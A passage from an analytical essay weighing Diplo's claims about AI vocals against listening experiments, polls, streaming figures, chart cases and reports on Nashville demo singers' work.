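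Developers are also trying to make this skill less necessary. ACE-Step 1.5 includes a language model that expands a vague request into a detailed plan, and its training included deliberately short prompts so that it could handle them. The obvious test would be to compare experts' prompts with novices' on the same model, but none of these papers does this. Diplo's five-minute batch of goth beats, as Midnight Rebels describes it, shows that he is quick, but not that his record collection made the beats better. I expect his knowledge to help more when he chooses between takes, because he then needs only to recognise a good vocal, not describe one.

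### Is a human mind still necessary?

Software can make a song with a vocal without a person guiding it, so Diplo's last claim is false if he meant that it can't. ACE-Step 1.5 can write the lyrics, set the key and tempo, and produce the recording from a single typed sentence. Software can also choose between takes. The YuE2 researchers generated eight candidates for each song and had software select one, mainly by a computed score for musicality. This raised the average on a broader quality measure from 6.73 to 6.96, although that measure includes the score used for the selection. Errors in the words also rose, from 8.4% to 9.8%.

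Human judgment still seems to add something to automatic scoring. The automatically selected YuE2 songs had a higher computed quality score than Suno v6's songs, but experts who compared the recordings preferred Suno v6 by 59.3% to 31.6%. This supports Diplo's view that taste matters, though better scoring models could narrow the gap between computed scores and expert preferences.

But one producer could make every decision in the right-hand column of the table without a singer, while the model supplies the tune, phrasing and tone that a singer would once have contributed.

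## Whether listeners prefer AI vocals in blind tests

Researchers have run many listening experiments on AI music, but few bear directly on Diplo's claim that some AI voices beat the best singer's take.

Many experiments test whether people can tell AI music from human music. Their results are a poor guide to what people like, because a listener can recognise a synthetic voice and enjoy it, or mistake it for a person's and find it dull. Fewer experiments test which recording listeners prefer when they don't know how each was made. Others measure the disclosure effect, the change in ratings when listeners learn that AI made a recording. Press reports often confuse these measures, and the best-known figure, that 97% of people can't tell the difference, doesn't measure preference.

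### The 97% figure

The 97% figure comes from a survey that the French streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned from the research firm Ipsos. In October 2025, 9,000 adults in eight countries listened to three tracks, two made by AI and one by people, and judged whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97% of the participants had failed.

O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants passed only if they judged all three tracks correctly, so someone who got two right counted as unable to tell the difference. Under this rule, a listener who is right about 90% of tracks would still fail 27% of the time, since 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27.

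Even so, guessing should have produced more passes than Deezer found. Someone who flips a coin for each track has a 12.5% chance, or (1/2)³, of getting all three right. Among 9,000 people, that would be about 1,125 passes, while the 3% pass rate Deezer found is about 270.

One possible explanation is that people assume a song is human unless something sounds wrong. Suppose that listeners hear no difference at all and answer "human" with probability h, whichever track is playing. To pass, they must answer "human" for the one human track and "AI" for the other two, which happens with probability

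h(1 − h)².

With h = 0.8, this is 3.2%, almost exactly Deezer's result, so listeners who heard no difference could have produced it by calling four in five tracks human. One very convincing AI track could also have led to a similar result, and Deezer didn't report results for individual tracks.

O'Brien played the three tracks to ten people. One of them passed, and the group judged 43% of the individual tracks correctly. With only thirty judgments, that isn't clearly different from guessing. Several people told him that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and answered "human". If that song was AI, they were marked wrong even though they had heard the difference.

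The choice of tracks is another weakness. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reported that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. A recording that old may sound odd to people for reasons unrelated to whether the singer is human. Deezer did not name the generator behind the other two. The test supports the modest conclusion that most people don't reliably pick out AI songs even when asked to. Deezer did not report which track participants liked best.

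### Telling AI songs from human ones

A more careful experiment suggests that how well listeners recognize AI music depends on what they compare it with. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists on the music site Jamendo. Some pairs were random, while others shared a genre and sounded alike according to a model that compares recordings. Participants heard two pairs of each kind and said which song AI had made, or answered "both", "neither" or that they couldn't tell. The researchers had 308 listeners after excluding people who failed an attention check or already knew one of the songs.

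When listeners tried to pick the AI song from a pair, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time for similar pairs and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. Diplo's situation is closer to the similar pairs, because a producer choosing between an AI vocal and a singer would use the same song for both. An AI vocal may therefore be easier to spot in a side-by-side comparison than the Deezer figure suggests.

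These percentages slightly overstate how well listeners did, because in 43% of answers they didn't pick one song. When the researchers counted all of those answers as wrong, listeners were right only 34% of the time.

Listeners seem to have identified many of the AI songs by their vocals. The researchers tagged the participants' 317 comments by topic, and "vocals" was the most common tag. Comments about the voice, the sound and the technical quality were more frequent among right answers than wrong ones. One listener called the voices on a track robotic and could not hear any "singing strategies (like head and chest voices)".

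The odds of a right answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for those who had played for less than one, and about 2.4 times as high for people who knew about AI music services as for those who didn't. Diplo has both advantages, so the fact that he was impressed carries some weight, although his judgment was not blind.

All of these Suno songs date from before March 2025, so none came from v5, the version Diplo was probably using. Results can differ widely between models. In the listening test in *SONICS* (2024), people heard 25-second clips and identified 82% of the Suno v3.5 songs as AI-generated, but only 23% of the songs from one Udio model. The researchers noted that Suno's vocals often sounded mechanical.

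Musical training may help less when there is little to hear except the notes. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) reports a test in which 71 musically trained listeners judged whether 18 melodies were human, AI or a collaboration. Their guesses were only weakly related to the true origin. If everyone judged every melody, the published figures imply a Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.1. The study is better evidence about AI composing than about AI singing.

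### Which recording listeners prefer

In the largest preference experiment, listeners liked Suno's music better than human recordings. For *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), Grötschla, Solak and colleagues generated 6,000 clips with 12 models and compared a sample of them with Jamendo recordings that carried the same descriptive tags. More than 2,500 people made 15,600 comparisons. In half of these, they chose the clip they preferred, and Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio all ranked above the human recordings.

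The researchers published a strength score for each model but not for the human recordings. If the scores sum to zero across all thirteen sources, as is conventional, listeners would prefer Suno v3.5 to a human recording about two times in three, and Udio slightly more than half the time.

This is a surprisingly good result for software from mid-2024, but it is not evidence about AI vocals, because every clip was a ten-second instrumental. The human recordings were also weaker competition than Diplo had in mind, since independent artists on Jamendo rarely have the budgets or engineers behind a Justin Bieber record. *TuneJury* (2026), which describes an automatic scorer trained on human preferences, also found the two Suno versions ahead of the human recordings in part of the same data. It reanalysed the same listeners' answers, so it is not a second experiment.

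An older generator did much worse. In *Generating Rhythm Game Music with Jukebox* (2024), listeners rated how musical excerpts were, giving the human ones an average of 3.83 out of 5 and the AI ones 2.85.

Listeners may prefer one recording but think another conveys emotion better. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Chaudhuri, 2025) compared one-minute instrumental tracks that were meant to be either calming or upbeat. About 51% of participants preferred the AI music and 43% the human music, but 59% thought the human music conveyed the intended emotion more effectively, against 34% for the AI music. If the same is true of singing, listeners might prefer an AI vocal but find that a human one conveys sadness better.

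Experiments on newer models usually leave out human musicians. On the public site described in *Music Arena* (2025), a visitor types a description, hears two generated tracks and picks one, or answers that they are tied or both bad. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a similar arena with a separate leaderboard for songs with vocals. According to the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), Artificial Analysis evens out the loudness of the tracks and removes information about who made them. Matching the loudness matters because people tend to prefer the louder of two recordings. But each system writes its own lyrics, so a song may win because of its words.

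A high position in such an arena doesn't show that a model sings well. *TuneJury* warns that the generators able to sing, such as Suno and Udio, may win because of their general production quality. *APEX* (2026), which predicts the popularity of AI songs, found listeners' preferences harder to predict for songs with vocals than for instrumentals. It attributes this to flaws in AI singing, but that is a guess, since the study didn't measure those flaws.

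The expert comparisons in *YuE2* were also between AI systems. The experts were evenly split between Suno v5 and the best of eight YuE2 songs, at 39.9% to 40.4%, but they clearly preferred Suno v6 to the same YuE2 selection. Suno therefore seems to have improved a good deal between those versions, so experiments on v3.5 probably understate what a producer can get today.

### The singing voice on its own

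The tests closest to Diplo's claim come from research on voice conversion, because listeners compare an unaccompanied voice with a real one. In the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge, paid listeners rate how natural research teams' systems sound on a five-point scale. In the 2023 round, the best system scored about 3.9, the same as recordings of real singers.

The 2025 round was harder because the systems had to change both the singer's voice and the way a phrase was sung, for example by making a plain phrase breathy. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (Violeta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best systems scored about 3.7 for naturalness, while the real singers again scored about 3.9. Each system got 480 ratings, and none matched the real recordings, though the best came close.

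The systems had the most trouble with breathy singing, slides between notes and vibrato, where their style accuracy was between 37% and 44%. Even falsetto, the easiest style, reached only about 49%. Violeta and colleagues suspect that the difficult styles are those that keep changing during a note. Pop singers rely on these effects to make a line sound intimate or strained.

These scores are hard to apply to Suno for two reasons. Some of the naturalness comes from the person who sang the original phrase, whereas Suno generates the whole performance. Suno is also trained on far more music than most of these research teams used, so its vocals may now be better than those of the research systems.

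Even a mediocre singer sounds natural, so naturalness alone doesn't make a voice what Diplo called "the best voice". Bruder, Poeppel and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Perceptual (but not acoustic) features predict singing voice preferences*, asked people how much they liked short sung excerpts and had them rate qualities such as pitch accuracy and breathiness. These ratings predicted which singers people liked, but acoustic measurements of the recordings did not. The average ratings of American listeners online agreed closely with those of German listeners in a laboratory. Ideas of "the best voice" are therefore partly shared, but researchers have to ask listeners which voices they prefer.

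### What a label changes

People might like an AI vocal in a blind test but turn against it once they learn it is AI. Experiments on this have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different reactions.

PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes a study in which 64 students heard AI-generated pop songs that the researchers had randomly labelled as human or AI. The label made no clear difference to their ratings. A sample this small could easily miss a modest effect, but a larger project had similar results. According to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found in three studies that people rated an AI song just as highly when it was labelled AI as when it was labelled human. But even when they enjoyed the AI music, they were 15–25% less willing to endorse it. That reluctance probably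 matters more than the ratings to singers and producers who depend on fans sharing songs.

Labels can also affect what listeners imagine. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes found that people imagined fewer and less engaging stories when music was attributed to AI than when the same music was attributed to a human composer. This fits the view of Vernon Reid and other critics that listeners want to hear from somebody, although the study was about composers, not singers.

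Diplo mostly makes dance music, where the disclosure effect may be weaker. The review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* describes an experiment in which an AI label lowered people's liking for human-sounding classical excerpts but did not consistently lower it for electronic music. People tend to associate electronic music with AI composers, as *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) notes, so the label probably surprises them less. The effect might be stronger for a sung chorus, because the voice is the part of a dance track that most obviously suggests a person.

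Even without labels, listeners' opinions of music are related to whether they think a human or AI made it. Of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI music in Lecamwasam and Chaudhuri's experiment, 32 thought a human had composed it. In the Jukebox study, listeners who thought an excerpt was human used 161 positive adjectives and 19 negative ones, while those who thought it was AI used 23 positive and 199 negative. Listeners may be prejudiced against music they think is AI, or they may conclude that a machine made a piece because they dislike it.

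### How to test Diplo's claim directly

Diplo compared AI takes he had picked with what he could expect from an excellent singer. Most of the experiments compare ordinary generated songs with whole recordings by human musicians. The tune, words and mix differ along with the voice, so a listener who prefers one recording may just like the song better.

A direct test would change only the vocal. A producer would make two versions of each of several unreleased songs, one with an AI vocal and one with a first-rate singer. Both versions would have the same melody, backing and loudness. Half the melodies should come from an AI generator and half from a human songwriter, because a tune may suit the voice that first sang it.

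To make the comparison fair, the producer could also spend a day with the generator and a day with the singer, and choose the best take from each. That matches how Diplo works, but it favours the software, which produces far more takes. The researchers should therefore also test randomly chosen takes from both, to see how much of any preference comes from selection.

Listeners would then hear the two versions in random order and say which they preferred, without knowing that AI was involved. Afterwards they could guess which voice was AI, and a separate group could hear the same pairs with labels. The researchers would need about 780 independent judgments to reliably detect a preference of 55% to 45%. They would also need many songs and singers, because testing a thousand people on one chorus would mostly show what they thought of that chorus. They could usefully add a second panel of professional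 producers, since Diplo was speaking as one.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this, so his claim remains unproven, though not absurd. Voice conversion has come close to real singers in naturalness, Suno's instrumentals beat independent artists' recordings two years ago, and the software has improved since. A carefully chosen AI take could plausibly match a competent session singer's for most listeners. To say AI would beat an excellent singer is a much bigger claim, especially on a slow, exposed vocal full of the breath and vibrato that the conversion systems handled badly.

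Diplo could try a small blind test himself. An engineer would only have to hide the file names of twenty AI takes and twenty takes by a singer Diplo admires, then ask him to pick the best one.

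## What listeners say they want and what they play

Listeners could prefer an AI vocal in a blind test and still reject it once they know what it is. Diplo doesn't expect them to care that it's AI. He thinks 99% of people treat music like food, choosing what is quick and cheap whatever they say they want. If he is right, listeners should play considerably more AI music than their answers to pollsters suggest.

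Most streaming users tell pollsters they would try an AI song, but in the available figures, AI songs make up very little of what people stream. Streaming services have made these songs hard to come across, though, and many people who play one don't know it's AI, so the amount of streaming is an imperfect measure of what listeners want.

### What people tell pollsters

The largest recent poll is the second Deezer and Ipsos survey, which Deezer published on 17 November 2026. It covered 9,000 people in eight countries, and 6,672 of them use a streaming service. 80% agreed that services should label all AI music, including songs made only partly with AI. 60% thought fully AI-generated tracks don't belong in the major charts alongside human ones.

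These answers concern honesty and fairness more than taste, since a person can want a label and still play the song. Two other questions are closer to Diplo's claim. Among streaming users, 61% would listen to fully AI-generated music "at least once, out of curiosity", though that doesn't mean they would keep listening. The poll also found that 41% would like to filter it out. That is less than half, so the poll doesn't show that the public as a whole rejects AI music.

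In the first edition, which Deezer (2025) published a year earlier, 66% said they would listen to an AI song once and 45% wanted a filter. People have apparently become a little less curious about AI songs and a little less keen to avoid them. In the first edition, 40% also said they would skip an AI song without listening.

Deezer has a commercial interest in finding that the public wants labels, because it licenses its AI detection software to other companies and advertises its own labels. Ipsos did the fieldwork, and the method of the first edition was respectable. Deezer (2025) describes an online survey of adults aged 18 to 65, with quotas to match each country's population. But respondents can agree that a company should label something without having to do anything themselves, and Diplo distrusts this kind of answer.

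In the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents thought it unacceptable for a favourite artist to create a full track using AI with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for one to use AI to produce, mix or master a track. A dance track by a human producer with an AI lead vocal falls between these cases, and people may well feel more strongly about the voice than about the mixing.

Opinion also varies by country. In Brazil, 61% agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. In the United States the figure was 37%, down 17 points in a year.

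A separate survey by the data company Luminate found a similar decline. Net interest, the share of people comfortable with AI in music minus the share uncomfortable with it, fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). About a third of people were indifferent. If everyone else took a side, roughly 23% were comfortable and 43%, still a minority, were uncomfortable.

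The fall was especially large among the youngest listeners, which counts against the expectation that resistance will fade as older generations die. In Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026), 54% of American musicians had positive feelings about generative AI tools in music, compared with 35% of non-musicians. So the angry musicians who answered Diplo don't speak for their whole profession, and many of the people he expects not to care do object.

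### How much AI music people play

Deezer has published the most detailed streaming figures. The company announced in October that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

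The fraud works because many services divide a pool of royalties according to each artist's share of all plays. Someone can upload many generated songs, have bots play them, and collect money that would otherwise go to other musicians. Deezer withholds royalties on the fake plays it detects. Plays by bots are not evidence of what people like.

If 85% of the plays are fake, 15% are genuine. Genuine plays of AI songs then make up between

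0.15 × 1% = 0.15% and 0.15 × 3% = 0.45%

of all streams on Deezer, or somewhere between one stream in 670 and one in 220. This is a rough estimate, because the fraud figure is for 2025 and the share of streams is for autumn 2026. "Up to 85%" is also a maximum. Deezer's earlier figure was up to 70%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*, and that would double the estimate to 0.3–0.9%. Even if only half of the plays were fake, genuine listening would come to 1.5% at most.

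Apple Music's figures are similar. Oliver Schusser, who runs the service, said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks it receives are "100% AI" but that they get less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. Apple uses its own detection software, so its figures are a fairly independent check on Deezer's. In a letter to the industry, described in 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*, Apple gave the share of listening more loosely as "significantly less than 1%". It put manipulated plays at under 0.5% of all plays on the service. Apple Music has no free tier, which makes large numbers of fake listeners more expensive to run.

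Spotify is much larger than Deezer, so a figure from it would be more useful, but it has published counts of tracks, not plays. Houghton (2026) reports in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks From Recommendations* that by October 2026 Spotify had pulled more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations that year. Houghton adds that Spotify has deleted over 75 million tracks, but Spotify had already announced that number in September 2025, and it covered spam of every kind.

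Comparing AI music's share of uploads (half) with its share of streams (one or two percent) makes it look less popular than it is. Uploading a generated song costs almost nothing, so the number of uploads mostly reflects how many songs people can make and how many fraudsters there are. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* that Deezer was planning by July to delete tracks that nobody had played for months.

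New songs also compete with older ones. Luminate found that, among the main genres in the United States, world music had the largest share of listening going to songs less than 18 months old, at 34%. New songs therefore get at most about a third of American listening overall. Nearly all AI songs are recent, so if Deezer's users divide their time in a similar way, AI songs would get at least 0.4–1.3% of genuine listening to new music, which is roughly three times the earlier estimate but still very little.

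### Songs with AI vocals that found an audience

A few songs made with AI have done far better than the average. Luminate ranked the most-streamed ones in the first 24 weeks of 2026.

| Song | Act | Streams in the US | Streams elsewhere | World rank | US rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)" | Chill77, Unjaps, Mikeeysmind | 17.6m | 210.7m | 282 | 4,802 |
| "Let Me Be" | The Second Voice | 10.1m | 75.6m | 2,185 | 9,253 |
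| "Entre tú y yo" | Tu Corrido Mx | 7.3m | 25.8m | 8,310 | 13,299 |
| "Valhalla Calling" | Ragal Ironbull | 6.6m | 26.0m | 8,479 | 14,914 |
| "Livin' on Borrowed Time" | Breaking Rust | 19.0m | 13.4m | 8,558 | 4,304 |

"Papaoutai (Afro Soul)" is a hit, with about 228 million streams in less than six months. It is also a new version of a 2013 hit by the Belgian singer Stromae, so its listeners were choosing a tune that millions already loved. The five songs together had about 412 million streams, or roughly one in every 6,000 streams worldwide. Jaime Marconette, a vice president at Luminate, said in the company's press summary (Luminate, 2026) that individual AI-generated tracks "have yet to make a profound, long-term impact" on what people consume.

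The list combines AI-generated songs, made from prompts with little human direction, with AI-assisted songs, in which people lead and use AI for jobs such as mastering. A track that Diplo produced himself around an AI vocal would not fit neatly into either category. Luminate can rank only the songs it knows use AI, so a song might never appear if its producer doesn't disclose an AI vocal.

#### "I Run"

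The closest known case to what Diplo described is "I Run", a dance track by the British duo HAVEN. (Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue). Walker sang the vocal and the duo used AI to make it sound like a woman's, according to Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'*. This was probably a form of voice conversion, and it let two men release a song with a female lead without hiring a female singer.

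The song had millions of plays on TikTok before its official release in October 2025. It sounded so much like the British singer Jorja Smith that she posted a video saying it wasn't hers. The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025) reports that TikTok and the streaming services removed it around 14 November, after industry bodies decided it broke copyright and impersonation rules. HAVEN. re-recorded it with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, and released the new version within about ten days. Smith's label said both versions infringed her copyright. According to Complex, the duo maintained they had not used Smith's voice as a reference when they transformed Walker's.

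"I Run" missed the main British and American charts because of the takedowns, so its absence doesn't show how much people wanted to hear it. Those charts combine streams and sales, and the American one also counts radio play. The song reached the top ten in Australia and Austria, according to the encyclopedia entry *I Run*, though the version with Aragon may have contributed. Mixmag reported 1.95 billion TikTok views for the song across about 503,000 videos. The people who made those videos chose the song, but viewers may have watched for other reasons.

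This is good evidence that an AI-processed voice doesn't put people off when they don't know about it. It is weaker evidence that they preferred it to a singer's voice, because part of its appeal was that it resembled a singer they already liked. The song was later released with an unaltered voice, but comparing the two versions' streams would not be a fair test of which voice listeners preferred, because the first version had already disappeared and a scandal had made the song famous.

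#### Xania Monet and Breaking Rust

Xania Monet is an AI singer created by Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi who turns her own words into R&B songs with Suno. In the autumn of 2025, "How Was I Supposed to Know" entered Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart at number 30. Fifteen stations were playing it, according to AllHipHop's *AI Artist Xania Monet Makes Billboard History*. The chart measures what radio stations decide to play, so the song's entry shows that some programmers thought their listeners would like it, or at least talk about it.

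The same song topped R&B Digital Song Sales, one of many specialist charts that MusicRadar's *Even Better Than The Real Thing?* distinguishes from the Hot 100, Billboard's main singles chart. Digital sales charts count paid downloads. Most people now stream music instead of buying downloads, so a few thousand sales in a week to devoted or curious buyers can probably put a song at the top of a single genre's download chart.

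Monet's streams are better evidence of an audience. She had more than 44 million in the United States by the time of the airplay debut, according to 92Q's *AI Artist Makes Billboard History & Sparks Debate About R&B's Future*. That would be a large total for most independent singers, but Americans play that many songs in about a quarter of an hour, based on Luminate's count of about 4 billion a day.

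A number one can be a misleading measure of an AI act's popularity. "Walk My Walk", by the AI country act Breaking Rust, topped the country digital song chart in mid-November 2025, DW reported. The act's most popular song of early 2026, "Livin' on Borrowed Time", was the most-streamed AI track in the United States but ranked 4,304th among all songs there.

### What the streaming figures miss

Services have deliberately limited how often people come across AI songs. Deezer keeps the AI songs it detects out of its recommendations and editors' playlists. Since late summer 2026, Spotify's policy has been to exclude music by "AI personas", profiles that don't represent a real person, from its recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026). These limits would reduce plays even if listeners liked AI songs,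 so low play counts alone don't show that listeners dislike them.

It is hard to tell how much difference this makes. Apple's figure suggests that it isn't the whole explanation, because Houghton describes Apple as relying mainly on checks before a track enters its catalogue. If Apple recommends AI songs on the same terms as other songs, its listeners have had more chances to play them and still rarely do. Most unknown human musicians also struggle to get recommended, and obscurity accounts for some of the AI songs' poor results.

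The detectors are a more serious problem for testing Diplo's claim, because Deezer's 1–3% covers only fully AI-generated tracks. If a producer writes the song, builds the beat and takes only the vocal from Suno, the detector may miss it, and the service would then count the track as human. AI vocals could be much more common in popular music than any of these figures suggest, and listeners could be playing them happily.

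Better data may come from Apple, which in August 2026 announced a "Made With AI" label for any track in which AI created a material part of the song, according to The Ankler. A lead vocal would presumably qualify. But Apple relies on record labels and distributors to declare the use of AI, and a producer who expects the label to put listeners off has a reason not to disclose it. Spotify's persona badge won't provide this data, because the company says that it is "not about how the music was made", as quoted in NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026).

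#### Choosing without knowing

A choice shows a person's preference only about things they know. Somebody who buys a burger knows that it isn't a salad, but somebody who saves an unlabelled song may not know that a model sang it. Saving the song shows that they like how it sounds, but not that they would still want it if they knew.

Many people seem to have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Yet about 57% of the 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October had at least one such track. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of people would have AI songs without realising it, because 74% and 57% add up to 131%. The share of newcomers with AI tracks is rising quickly. It was 43% earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets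 users on any streaming service check their playlists*.

The 57% sounds as if it contradicts the tiny share of streams, but the two fit together well. Suppose each newcomer has saved 500 songs and each song has the same small chance p of being AI-generated. The chance of having at least one is then

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰,

which equals 57% when p is about 0.17%, or one song in 600. That is within the range of genuine listening estimated from Deezer's fraud figures. The library size is a guess, and some people will have saved many AI songs while others have none, which would raise the average. Still, a majority of people can own an AI song while AI remains a very small part of what they play.

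This gives Diplo some support, since many people evidently don't check who or what is singing. But he said that people knowingly buy something other than what they claim to want, and these listeners may not have known what they were hearing. To test his claim, researchers would have to watch what people do once they have the information and an easy way to act on it.

Deezer has promised something close to that test by introducing a switch before the end of 2026 that removes fully AI-generated music from a user's search results. If 41% of streaming users say they want such a filter but only 3% turn it on, Diplo's cynicism about surveys will look justified. Low use could have other causes, though. People rarely change their settings, and Deezer's users may feel less need for a filter because the service already keeps AI songs out of its recommendations.

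### Who saves the money

A deeper problem with the food comparison is that cheap food saves customers money and fast food saves them time, but an AI vocal saves listeners neither. A streaming subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether the singer is Justin Bieber or an AI model, and either song starts at once. Listeners' choices therefore can't show that they would trade artistry for a lower price. At equal prices they mostly play human singers, whether from preference, habit or lack of exposure to AI music.

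Listeners' extra spending doesn't fit Diplo's 99% figure very well. American CD sales rose 16% in the first half of 2026, to 16.3 million, and Luminate attributes much of the increase to BTS's *Arirang*, which had Diplo as one of its executive producers. Shops such as Target and Walmart sold about 727,000 physical copies. Buyers could have streamed the album at no extra cost, but they chose a slower and more expensive way to own music by seven particular people.

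Listeners also don't seem to be in a hurry for new songs. Dance and electronic music, Diplo's own field, was the fastest-growing genre in the United States in the same period, with streams up 18.9%. Songs from 2015 to 2017, the years of "Lean On", took half of the genre's top ten places. One of the songs Luminate mentions is "Closer", by the Chainsmokers with the singer Halsey. AI generators can make a new dance track in seconds, but many people apparently prefer songs they know from ten years ago.

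AI singers save the producer time and money. Diplo doesn't have to pay a singer or wait for a session, and he can try forty voices in an afternoon. His description of people who want the best result quickly and cheaply fits him, and perhaps his competitors, better than it fits their audience.

This isn't much comfort to singers, because producers decide whom to hire. Even if listeners slightly prefer a human voice, a producer could still use an AI one, as long as listeners don't dislike it enough to stop playing the song. The third of people who are indifferent to AI music won't stop, and neither will those who never find out the voice is AI.

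## What is known about singers' work and the driving job

In his line about driving for Uber, Diplo assumes that musicians who refuse AI will lose their income, that they can replace it by driving, and that robotaxis will eventually take the driving jobs too. There is fairly good evidence about drivers, but the evidence about singers is mostly anecdotal. In those anecdotes, songwriters consistently use AI mainly for demos, where hired singers are easiest to replace.

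### Which singing jobs are easiest to replace

Clients can most easily replace a singer with AI when nobody will ask who sang. A demo is only used to persuade an artist to record the song, and a guide vocal, which shows the band or the lead singer how the tune goes, is left out of the finished record. Work on uncredited choruses for dance tracks and short sung parts in advertisements is also at risk, but the public hears those, so the AI vocal has to be good enough to release. A female singer got the job on HAVEN.'s "I Run" only after the streaming services had removed the AI version.

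Concerts are much safer, because the audience has paid to see the singer. Work that sells because the singer is famous is fairly safe too. A producer could generate a better chorus than Justin Bieber's and still sell fewer records, because Bieber's fans want to hear him.

Some singers move from anonymous work to better jobs, as Loren Allred did with "Never Enough". If songwriters stop hiring demo singers, fewer people will get that kind of chance, and the loss could take years to show up in any statistics.

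### What songwriters say about demos

Most of the reporting comes from Nashville, where professional songwriters pitch songs to country stars. Trannie Anderson, who has written for Reba McEntire, told The Verge that AI is "ubiquitous" there, "from entry-level songwriters to the top dogs", according to Futurism's *The San Francisco Sound*. Songwriters mainly use it for demos, and some send stars such as Jelly Roll and Dustin Lynch demos sung in synthetic versions of the stars' own voices, which a human demo singer can only imitate.

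WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, also heard about songwriters using AI to alter the voices on their demos. Someone still has to sing, but it can be the songwriter.

AI-generated music can impress professional musicians. In *Suno Demos*, Lefsetz (2026) retells a story from Kenny Greenberg, who was in the studio with the country star Kenny Chesney. Chesney played a demo of a song he wanted to record and asked for one instrument's sound to be copied exactly. Greenberg then told him that Suno had made it. The AI demo led to a session with human musicians, but part of their job was to imitate the software.

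In RealClearBooks' *A.I. Panic Hits Music City* (2026), a songwriter describes an AI recording of a song. Not long ago, an equally polished recording would have taken the writer thousands of dollars and a couple of days with a producer, session musicians and engineers. The AI did the work of the whole studio, so the singer's fee was only part of the saving. The writer, who also sings, thought the AI had possibly sung the song "better than I ever could". It also added a minor chord in the bridge and a higher final chorus, which the writer noted as useful ideas.

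Not every AI demo is a lost job, though, because many songwriters could never have spent thousands of dollars on a song that nobody had agreed to record. *The AI Music Vibe Shift Is Real in 2026* (2026) reports that Autumn Rowe, who has credits on songs for Dua Lipa and Jon Batiste, is using Suno to update old demos of songs that no artist ever recorded. Rowe also says that many of her peers have placed songs with artists by making the demos in Suno. Those placements can create paid studio work for other people, even though no singer was paid for the demo.

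Publishers, who license songs and collect royalties for their writers, seem to disagree about AI demos. Publisher Eric Olson told The Verge that he encourages writers to use AI for song samples because it saves so much time. But a person who pitches songs told WYSU (2026) that publishers are "incredibly wary" of anything with any trace of AI, because they can't tell who created what. Some publishers would rather go back to rough recordings of a voice and a guitar. This would protect human songwriting but not necessarily help demo singers, because songwriters can usually sing on rough recordings themselves.

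### What is missing from the evidence on singers

These accounts of the change come mostly from songwriters and publishers, who buy demo singing. Much less comes from demo singers themselves, and there is no figure for how many sessions they have lost. In Nashville Scene's *Making Room for Home Studios*, a Nashville musician named Eastwood says colleagues are already losing money to AI, but he is talking about people behind the scenes, including those who do mastering. The Independent covered a joint report in which British creators' organisations blame AI for lost jobs, but the report includes illustrators, photographers and writers as well as performers.

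Lost work of this kind is hard to count because singers may never find out about it. Voice actors are in a similar position. *The State of Voiceover* (2026), a survey by the National Association of Voice Actors, included a question on how they found out. The answers included that the client had told them a synthetic voice was replacing them and that the work had stopped with little or no notice. A demo singer whose regular client stops calling may not know whether the client has switched to Suno, found a cheaper singer or given up songwriting.

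Even a reliable record of falling income would not show that AI was responsible. Streaming royalties were low before music generators existed, and home recording had already taken work from studios. *The Musicians Union map*, from Queen Mary University of London, sets out musicians' hopes and fears about AI. One fear is that automated orchestral programs reduce the need for session musicians. The example given is Spitfire Audio, which is known for libraries of recorded instruments, and producers were using such libraries long before Suno existed.

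ArtsJournal's *Performing artists* describes a survey by SMU DataArts and the artist Annie Dorsen of how generative AI affects performers' income, a subject with "lots of discussion but little hard data". The survey was open until 8 September 2026 to people in theatre, dance and live music, so it may miss much of the studio work that AI vocals threaten most.

### The forecast of a 24% loss

The best-known estimate of musicians' losses is a forecast that leaves out singers' fees. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) announced that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for songwriters and composers, commissioned the forecast from the consultancy PMP Strategy, whose *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) explains the method.

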